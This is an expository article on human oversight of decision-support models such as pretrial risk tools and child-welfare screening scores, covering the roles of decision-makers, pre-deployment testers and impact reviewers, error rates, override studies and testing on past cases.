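# Human Oversight of Decision-Support Models: Testing Before Deployment and Reviewing Impact Afterwards

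## Decision-support models and the three human roles around them

A decision-support model is a computer model that takes in facts about a case and gives a score, flag or recommendation to the person who makes the decision. Judges use these models when setting the terms of a defendant's release before trial, doctors when reading scans, caseworkers when choosing which job seekers to send on a training course, and military commanders when choosing targets. Some are large neural networks, while others are tables of points that a clerk could add up on paper.

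Three groups of people influence what a decision-support model does: those who use it to make decisions, such as judges and doctors; those who test it before an organisation puts it into regular use; and those who later examine how it performed and how it affected people. The phrase "human in the loop" usually brings to mind only the first group. Testers and reviewers see different things from the decision-makers and can change different things, and some of a model's faults show up only in the material that testers and reviewers work with.

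### A bail case from start to finish

The Public Safety Assessment is a tool US courts use to score defendants before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 past cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The tool uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, current charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates, to estimate separately how likely the person is to miss a hearing, to be arrested again while on release, and to be arrested again for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the programme that helps courts use the tool, lists the points for each fact in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

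For example, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has a pending charge and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. To score his risk of missing a hearing, the tool adds 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, then converts the total of 4 to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. To score his risk of a new arrest, it adds 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, then converts the total of 7 to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. He has 2 points for violence, and the tool raises its "violence flag" at 4. If police had arrested him for assault instead, he would have received 2 more points for violence, which would have raised the flag, and his other two scores would have stayed the same.

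Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand. Software must calculate the three scores, and a report must show them separately to the judge, beside all nine facts. A local policy team, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police, decides how the scores translate into release conditions. The team writes a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of release, from court reminders alone up to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the judge first decides whether to release the defendant at all, because detention is not in the grid. The judge then weighs the suggested level against the seriousness of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims say, and facts such as the defendant's job and housing. A departure from the suggested level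 is called an override. The guide advises teams to limit the kinds of case in which judges make overrides, because too many exceptions would make the grid meaningless.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A risk score is the model's estimate of how likely an outcome is. A threshold is the value above which the model flags a case (4 points is enough for the violence flag). The model can make two kinds of error when it applies a threshold. It can flag a case it shouldn't, which is a false positive, or fail to flag one it should, which is a false negative. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* describes the same two errors in targeting, where one can miss a real threat or see a threat where none exists.

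The expected number of each kind of error depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome is truly present. Suppose a model scores 10,000 cases with a base rate of 7% and correctly classifies 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives.

| | Outcome truly present | Outcome truly absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 right flags | 1,860 false positives | 2,420 |
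| Not flagged | 140 false negatives | 7,440 rightly left alone | 7,580 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Only 23% of the flags are right (560 out of 2,420), even though the model classifies 80% of positives and 80% of negatives correctly. Negatives are so numerous that the fifth it wrongly flags outnumber the four fifths of positives it catches. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of positives that the model catches and *c* the share of negatives that it clears, the share of flags that are right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)). At a base rate of 30%, the same model would produce 2,400 right flags and 1,400 wrong ones, so 63% of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a rule that never flagged anyone would be correct in 93% of the cases in the table but would miss all 700 positives.

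Raising the threshold removes both correct and incorrect flags, so fewer people are wrongly flagged but the model misses more true cases. Which error is worse depends on what action follows a flag, so choosing a threshold is partly a value judgment.

A model's scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk turn out positive. A model that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. Where the bail tool's developers built and checked it, people with a score of 1 succeeded about 90% of the time, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research warn that a court adopting the tool does not know its own figure until it has used the tool and analysed the results. Calibration is also not enough, because a model that gave all 10,000 people a 7% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between them.

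A judge cannot tell from a flag whether the case belongs to the 560 or to the 1,860. The judge may have information about the defendant that the model lacks, but people in this position often miss a model's errors. Filling in the table requires many cases and a record of their outcomes.

### Who acts when, and on what

The people around a decision-support model fill three roles. The case decision-maker decides individual cases while seeing the model's output. The pre-deployment tester examines the model, or people working with it, before regular use begins. The impact reviewer examines decisions that people have already made.

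| | Case decision-maker | Pre-deployment tester | Impact reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they act | While the case is open | Before regular use | After decisions, sometimes years after |
| What they see | One case: the score, the file, often the person | Many past, live or invented cases | Many decided cases, with overrides and known outcomes |
| What they can change | The decision in that case | The model, the threshold, the instructions to users, or the launch itself | Later use of the model, and sometimes old decisions that need reopening |
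| What they answer for | That decision and the reasons for it | The judgement that the model is fit for this use | The account of what the model did and whether its use should go on |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital model that scores head scans for bleeding. The radiologist or emergency doctor on duty looks at the suspect region, reads the image and decides about the patient. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change over time in the cases or the data that alters the model's performance. Gaube and colleagues distinguish "real-time" oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs before they do harm, from "systemic" oversight, in which someone studies days or weeks of aggregate data to prevent future harm. Systemic oversight covers unequal treatment of two groups of patients,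 because this is a pattern across many scans. In a further "compliance" layer, someone enforces rules and contracts, as when a hospital officer orders retraining in response to patient reports.

Nobody in this example tests the model before it arrives. Much of the writing on human oversight also omits this step, since it starts from a system already in operation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), accepts that oversight can happen before deployment but concentrates on real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. That reasoning is right for a single case but less persuasive for errors that come from the base rate, because a judge who can disregard any one of the 1,860 wrong flags has no way of learning how many there are.

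Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have the power to make a relevant difference, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and intend to do the job. These conditions help compare what the roles can achieve. The judge has power over the case but knows little about the error rates, while a tester may know the error rates exactly but have no power, for instance if the agency has fixed the launch date and will go ahead whatever the results. Sterz and colleagues don't count performance monitoring or engineering decisions as human oversight, so they use the term more narrowly than Gaube and colleagues do.

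### First-degree and second-degree overseers

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, sorts overseers by their influence on the initial decision. A first-degree overseer, such as the bail judge, has counterfactual influence, meaning that they could change how the initial decision comes out. A second-degree overseer, such as an auditor or appeal body, can only correct the decision after it has been made. At Meta, the content moderators who decide whether a post stays up are first-degree overseers, while the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is second-degree. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had taken down.

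Impact reviewers are second-degree overseers, but pre-deployment testers are harder to classify. Suppose testers find that the violence flag misses too many people and persuade the tool's developer to lower the threshold from 4 points to 3. Every defendant with 3 points then gets a flag he would not otherwise have had. The testers have changed what judges see in more cases than any one judge will hear, which looks like first-degree influence. Yet they decide no cases, and their daily work resembles an auditor's. Laux has the same difficulty with developers, because whoever sets the score at which a bank's system rejects a card payment shapes every later rejection. Laux would decide case by case whether developers should have oversight duties.

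A later version of the distinction, in Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), helps somewhat. It depends on whether the process can produce a decision without the human. If it cannot, the human is a gate, or "constitutive". If it produces decisions by default and the human can stop or alter them, the human is a switch, or "corrective". A system that waits for approval has a gate, and one that gives a person thirty seconds to object has a switch, even if the two screens look alike. A judge who receives a risk score is a gate. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role, so the judge, in that role, is not an overseer, whereas Laux's earlier scheme made the judge an overseer of the first degree.

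They then divide corrective work by when it happens. Someone may intervene before an output takes effect, review logs afterwards and adjust future behaviour, or set limits in advance. Setting limits in advance is closest to what a tester does, but it counts as corrective work only if people can revisit the limits while the system is in service; otherwise it counts as design. The scheme therefore includes a tester who sets a provisional threshold and returns to check it, but not one who certifies the system and has no further involvement.

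Baum and Laux see a problem when one person holds two of these roles. A judge who must rule on every case and also notice when the tool has gone wrong lacks distance from the process and is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output with too little independent checking. Their main remedy is to have an independent person review the cases in aggregate.

### Practical and strategic decision-makers

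Somebody also has to choose the model and decide what it is for. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) calls this person the strategic decision-maker and the person who handles individual cases the practical decision-maker. In its example, an employment service uses a model that predicts a job seeker's chances of finding work from facts such as age, gender and care duties, and recommends, say, a funded course. A caseworker makes the final choice and may consider information the model doesn't receive. The strategic decision-maker, a politician or senior official, chose the model to lower unemployment or to narrow a gap between groups. In the bail case, the judge is the practical decision-maker and the local policy team is largely the strategic one.

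Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that caseworkers can undo the strategic choice with very few overrides. They tested this on a standard set of 506 housing records, using a classifier that traded accuracy against two fairness goals. When a practical decision-maker could change 1% of the decisions, a wide range of weightings of the two goals led to the same results, so the official's chosen weighting no longer settled the outcome. In a second test, they corrected recommendations to match the outcomes recorded in the data. The more recommendations they corrected, the worse the fairness results became, because the historical record was biased.

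No caseworkers took part in these experiments, so they show only what overrides could do. In a third test, separate decision-makers each pursued the right goals for their own part of the population. One fairness measure came out better than under a single policy for everyone, and the other came out worse. Still, an official who compares only the models themselves may choose the wrong one, because the result depends on the model and caseworkers together. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the best outcome under the least helpful overrides caseworkers could make. An official who would rather not assume the worst needs testers to find out before deployment how caseworkers behave with the model, and reviewers to find out afterwards how they behaved.

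### What the human is there for

Whether a tester can do part of a judge's job depends on the purpose of involving a human. In 2023, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic set out five purposes of human control and argued that the purpose should determine when in a system's life a human is involved.

For safety and precision, the human belongs wherever evidence shows that a human reduces harm. For responsibility, institutions have more freedom, and even an arbitrary assignment can work if everyone knows who answers for what. For morality and dignity, a human may be needed at the moment of decision. For democratic engagement and consent, the people whom the model scores need a role, and they need to understand the model well enough to challenge it. For institutional stability, her fifth purpose, the mere appearance of control can sometimes be enough to keep people's trust.

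Testing serves safety most directly. Davidovic leans towards placing the human at the deployment stage for this purpose, but she treats the placement as an empirical question, so someone has to run the comparison to answer it. Testing can also partly serve responsibility if a named person vouches for the model. Defendants can cite published error rates in a challenge, but testing cannot give them a hearing. Stability is a purpose to treat with caution, because a test report may reassure the public even if the test was poor.

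Testing may do nothing to protect dignity. Davidovic reports that, on most accounts, a dignified death in war involving a machine requires a human to be the final link in the chain and, in a meaningful sense, the immediate cause. Testers finish their work before anyone knows who the target will be, so better testing does not help meet this requirement. She thinks similar reasons might apply to end-of-life care and social services. Someone who thinks dignity requires only accurate and unprejudiced treatment would not accept these reasons.

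*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) responds to the objection that human judgement during development and testing provides enough control. Davidovic agrees that humans need not decide at every step, but argues that when their judgement is too far from the outcome, it no longer serves most of the purposes people wanted it for, including safety and responsibility. Her test is whether human intentions can still explain why one target was hit and not another. She argues that they cannot when agents built on large language models fuse battlefield data, because such agents break a commander's goal into their own sub-goals and reorder them as their stored memory of earlier events changes. The bail tool, by contrast, uses a table of points that does not change between testing and the courtroom, so a tester who approved the table can explain any score it later produces,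 though not how the judge uses that score.

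## What the person deciding a case can and cannot correct

Most rules on decision-support models rely on the person deciding a case to catch the model's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these require. Green uses "human oversight" to mean only the judgement a person makes when a model gives a particular output, so his criticism applies to judges, police officers and caseworkers. It does not address what testers and reviewers can achieve.

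### Green's argument

Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency can avoid such a rule by having an employee approve every output, and the rule changes nothing in a court or child-welfare office where a person already makes the final decision. Another fourteen documents rely on the decision-maker's discretion to override the model. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, which means that the person can disagree with the model, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

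Green cites experiments and field studies that contradict these hopes. People who are allowed to override a model tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of an output don't help people use it better, and can make them trust it more when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green also argues that the failures have a structural cause, because an agency adopts a model that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge the model's predictions, which is harder than predicting. This argument is strongest where the staff have only the information that the model has. A caseworker who has just spoken to a caller may have information that the model lacks, and so can see that a particular score is wrong even if the model predicts better overall.

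Green argues that the policies also do harm because they make a poor model look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work but admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a tool that is not allowed to change any decision.

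### Where people follow the model and where they override it

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when they act on a wrong flag despite evidence against it.

London police officers made commission errors, accepting wrong matches from the system, when they tried out live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments from the control room for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. The system compared passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer looked at each pair of images and decided, on the balance of probability, whether the match was credible. Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse, officers accepted 26 and rejected 16. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on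 the other 22 showed that 14 matches were wrong and 8 were right.

The officers accepted 62% of the matches, although only 19% of all matches were verifiably correct. Their screening probably did some good. Leaving aside the four people lost in the crowd, it raised the share of correct matches from 8 in 38 to 8 in 22 if all 16 rejected matches were wrong. But a match that is credible on the balance of probability should be right more often than not, and the ones they accepted were right about a third of the time. In the first two deployments, officers accepted all five matches they could act on, and all five were wrong. They first rejected a match almost midway through the third deployment. Fussey and Murray call this tendency to accept matches a "presumption to intervene".

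In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them to predict accurately how defendants would behave if released. Some participants saw a model's risk score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the score made participants more accurate, but that they still did significantly worse than the model alone. The score lowered false positives for both Black and white defendants, but it affected the two groups differently when the risk was high.

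In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen added a lending task and varied how participants saw and used the score. Participants could not reliably judge the model's accuracy in any version. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen found that a risk score leads people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing. This weakens the hope that a judge will supply the considerations a model leaves out, because the score itself leads people to give them less weight. However, the participants were online workers, not judges, and Green and Chen themselves call for evaluation in real settings.

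Bail judges, by contrast, often override the recommendations of a decision-support tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the tool in about 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

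Angelova and colleagues tested whether these overrides helped by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranks defendants as the tool does but prefers to release more of them gets the same result as the tool. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, a problem known as selective labels. But the court assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so strict and lenient judges faced similar people. The researchers could therefore use what happened to defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate what those detained by strict judges would have done.

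They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. These figures depend on the extrapolation from lenient judges. If one ignores the random assignment and assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, but all of them describe one city and one tool.

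The type of task may explain why police officers accept too much of a model's output and judges too little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a correct answer already exists, and the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in forecasts of what someone will do. The two studies fit this pattern, since comparing two faces is a diagnostic task and setting bail requires a forecast. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find no sign in the research that judges rely on risk tools too much.

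Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the risk a decision poses to the judge, because a release that goes badly may be easier to defend if the tool advised it.

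### People who did correct the model

The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores, so the difference seems to lie in how they used private information, meaning facts the judge could see but the tool did not use. The report on each defendant included details of the charge, the home address and a pretrial officer's notes on aggravating factors. In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources. The weaker judges said they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and in practice they relied too much on an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

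The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows that after these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points. The better judges' rate stayed roughly the same after such cases. The two groups had similar years of experience, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

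The strongest evidence of useful overrides comes from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016 a model has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high.

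De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and used the fault as a natural experiment, drawing on 11,802 referrals. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had picked out real risk. The workers' corrections were weaker when the displayed score was too high. They screened in 66% of all cases the system marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake, so most families with a mistaken mandatory flag still faced an investigation.

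De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The workers could look up the original records, which still held the right information when the model's inputs did not. They also heard the call, and they had learned the job before the model was in use, so they knew how to read a file without a score. The researchers could not vary these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most. It is also an open question whether workers hired later would do as well.

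Allowing people to override a model's recommendations can narrow or widen racial gaps. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a later finding from Allegheny that the model's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes the reverse in Kentucky, where judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

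### Errors in one case and errors across many

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) bases its case for an override power on two situations, when the data are wrong and when the case is unusual. The decision-maker can discover either from a single file. A defendant's record may list a missed hearing on a day when he was in hospital, or a caller may describe an injury that no database contains. The decision-maker needs access to the evidence and time to look at it, but no statistics.

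Other faults, such as unequal treatment of two groups, are patterns across many cases. Each true case that the model misses looks like an ordinary low score. If the threshold is too high, the caseworker sees a series of unflagged cases, each of which might be harmless, and usually never learns how they ended. Drift is even harder to notice, because the caseworker would have to compare current cases with those from months or years before.

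In Allegheny, workers could see when a family's score did not fit its records, and they often acted on that. But as far as De-Arteaga and colleagues report, they corrected hundreds of separate decisions without tracing the errors to a fault in the database. They saw only the score, not its inputs. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the zeros, though it might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

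### How many cases it takes to see a gap

Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases from one group and 15% of cases from another. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed from each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of finding a gap when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of finding the gap if it is real. The formula then gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group, all with known outcomes.

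Allegheny's hotlines record 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). If 30 workers shared them equally, each would take 500. A worker with equal numbers of calls from the two groups would see about 25 errors in one and 37 or 38 in the other. Chance often produces a difference that large, and a test on 250 cases per group would detect the real gap only about 40% of the time. The worker would need nearly three years to collect 680 cases from each group, while the whole county would collect them in about five weeks.

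Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the person deciding learns the true outcome of every case. Workers in Allegheny screen in only about 45% of calls, so they get no investigation findings on the rest. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study averaged about 180 cases a year and released 83% of defendants. A judge whose cases were split equally between two groups would therefore see outcomes for about 75 released defendants from each group a year, and would need nine years to reach 680.

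The figure of 680 also combines both kinds of error. To compare the share of true cases that the model misses, a reviewer needs 680 true cases from each group. At a base rate of 7%, that means about 9,700 cases per group, and the groups together would require more than a year of Allegheny's calls. But about 60 cases per group are enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 30% one, so a caseworker who kept a tally and learned the outcomes could find a gap that large within months.

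Small numbers also limit what reviewers can conclude. Across all ten London deployments, police spoke to only 28 people after a match. In a later chapter, *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Fussey and Murray argue that this is too few for firm conclusions about ethnic differences. The official evaluation had found no statistically significant difference in performance between ethnic groups, but with so small a sample it could easily have missed one.

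A judge's own skill is hard to measure for the same reason. The average judge made around 32 overrides a year, about 18% of her cases, and could not observe how the people she detained would have behaved if released. She could not tell whether she belonged to the 10% or the 90%. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this only by comparing dozens of judges over more than three years.

### Support, deference or a shift to testing and review

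De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should make it easier for staff to recognise a wrong score. In practice this would mean keeping the original records available to staff and teaching new staff to decide without the model. Green, despite his doubts, mentions evidence that people do better when they must record a preliminary decision before seeing the model's output. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford when setting bail. These measures could improve decisions in individual cases, but they would not give anyone the 680 cases.

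Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore a model's advice just when it would help them most. Decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit themselves in advance to following the model, and if they do not, others may make the commitment for them. The bail results support him for most judges in that city. However, people may be less willing to accept this arrangement. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found in an online experiment that 66% of participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human adviser when they had to delegate the decision fully. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could intervene, though having a human in the loop made the decisions less accurate.

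Allegheny is a difficult case for Himmelreich because workers bound to follow the model would have left families uninvestigated when a database returned zeros. A commitment to defer could make an exception for plain data errors, but someone would have to judge what counts as one, and the weaker bail judges presumably also thought they had good reasons to override the model.

Green would shift responsibility to institutions by requiring them to justify a model, and any human oversight of it, before using it. The evidence on overrides supports at least part of that shift, since a caseworker can correct a wrong record but cannot measure an error rate from her own cases. Deference to the model would make the shift more urgent, because if nobody may override it, any fault its testers miss goes straight into the decisions.

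## Testing the model on past cases before anyone uses it

The cheapest way to test a decision-support model is to run it on closed cases. The tester takes files that the developer did not use to build the model, gives the model only the facts that staff had at the time, and compares each score with what happened next. An archive can supply thousands of cases at once, and a bad result harms nobody. However, an archive holds only what an institution chose to record about the people it dealt with, and a tester who ignores this can get an impressive result that shows very little about how well the model works.

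### What the model predicts and what the decision needs

Developers train a model to predict one recorded outcome, known as the label. The decision it supports often depends on something no database records directly, such as how ill a patient is. The tester's first job is to compare the label with what the decision depends on.

US health systems use a commercial model to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing attention and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) that the model predicted patients' health costs, not their illness. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone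 above the 97th percentile of risk and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The same score meant different levels of illness because unequal access to care had kept spending on Black patients lower.

A tester who compared the scores with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, such models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The true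 gap may have been larger, because chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question for this step, which is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Answering it requires a second measure of need, though not necessarily for every case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels, using 1,024 records (3% of the data). It found that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased label.

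Courts have a similar problem because their records show arrests and convictions rather than the crimes people commit. Recorded reoffending depends partly on how many police officers patrol an area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in tests that use missed hearings, which a court records itself.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

An archive of bail cases doesn't show what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. One shortcut is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. This works only if judges detained people for reasons that appear in the data. If a judge reacted to a gang tattoo that wasn't recorded, the detained defendants may have been riskier than released defendants with the same score.

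It is more honest to calculate bounds on how often the model's flags were right. Suppose the model flags 200 past defendants as likely to miss court. Judges released 80 of them, of whom 40 missed court, and detained the other 120. If none of the 120 would have missed court, 20% of the flags were right (40 of 200). If all of them would have, 80% were right (160 of 200). The archive alone cannot narrow this range because it doesn't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

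Comparing strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did, can narrow the range for the share of flags that were right. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and its most lenient judge had 200 flagged defendants and released 160, of whom 88 missed court. Only the outcomes for the 40 jailed defendants are unknown, so between 44% and 64% of the flags were right. Because cases were assigned at random, roughly the same range applies to the other judges' flagged defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in a 2018 study of bail. The researchers used several assumptions to simulate how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved. The method doesn't work in an office that gives the hardest cases to its most senior staff.

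An agency that decides whom to inspect can do better by inspecting some people at random. Rotterdam did this with welfare recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Random inspection shows how common the outcome is among people nobody suspected, but it means investigating many innocent people. A court cannot easily do the same, because it would have to release people a judge considers dangerous.

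### Scores that compare two decisions

Even a perfect forecast of what a defendant would do if released doesn't show whether bail would change that behavior. Past records also mix cases that staff handled differently. If doctors treated the sickest patients and most recovered, a model trained on the results may rate similar patients as low risk. A counterfactual risk score avoids this error by estimating the outcome under one stated decision, such as release or no treatment.

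Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, extend this idea to the outcomes under every available decision. With two decisions, release and cash bail, they distinguish four types of defendant:

| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Bail helps only when it would prevent a rearrest. An ordinary risk score groups these cases with those in which the person would be rearrested even with bail, because in both the person would be rearrested if released without it.

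Let *p*₀ be the chance of rearrest after release, *p*₁ the chance after bail, and *c* the harm of imposing bail, on a scale where a new crime counts as 1. The expected harm is *p*₀ for release and *c* + *p*₁ for bail, so bail is worthwhile only if *c* is less than *p*₀ − *p*₁. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released, and bail would lower it to 10% for one and leave it unchanged for the other. If *c* is 0.2, bail is worthwhile only for the first defendant, although both have the same risk score. Imai and colleagues also let the user add a penalty for regret, such as regret over imposing bail on someone who would not have been rearrested if released.

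Researchers can observe each defendant's outcome under only one decision, so they can't count how many defendants belong to each type. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the losses assigned to the two possible outcomes add together, with neither loss depending on the other outcome. The calculation then needs only the average rearrest rate under each decision and a record of everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome.

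Imai and colleagues applied the method to data on 9,855 cases from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties. Judges there made their first decision from a file, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files, including the police's sworn accounts of each arrest. The researchers' record of what the judges saw is therefore plausibly complete, although judges could also run their own searches of criminal histories. A complete record is much less plausible where the judge meets the defendant. Whether judges did better with or without the tool depended on how heavily the analysis counted bail, crime and regret against a decision. The researchers did not build a score that a court could use.

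### Better than what?

Testers often use AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a model ranks cases. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the outcome being predicted occurred gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. These tools make many errors, but the right comparison is with current human practice, because judges also make many errors and a court that rejects a tool will still rely on its judges.

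Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison for bail, using a model they had trained themselves. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges, probably because it was more consistent.

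Models can also do worse than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations had a higher error rate than judges working alone and would have resulted in cash bail unnecessarily often. A strong result for one model in one court is therefore no reason to assume that another model will outperform judges elsewhere.

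Human performance is also hard to measure. A judge may detain someone for reasons other than risk, and counting this as a failed prediction understates her accuracy. Experiments avoid this problem by asking people only for predictions, but they can overstate how accurate people are in practice. Participants in one well-known experiment learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Experiments also tend to supply only relevant facts, whereas real case files also contain much that is irrelevant.

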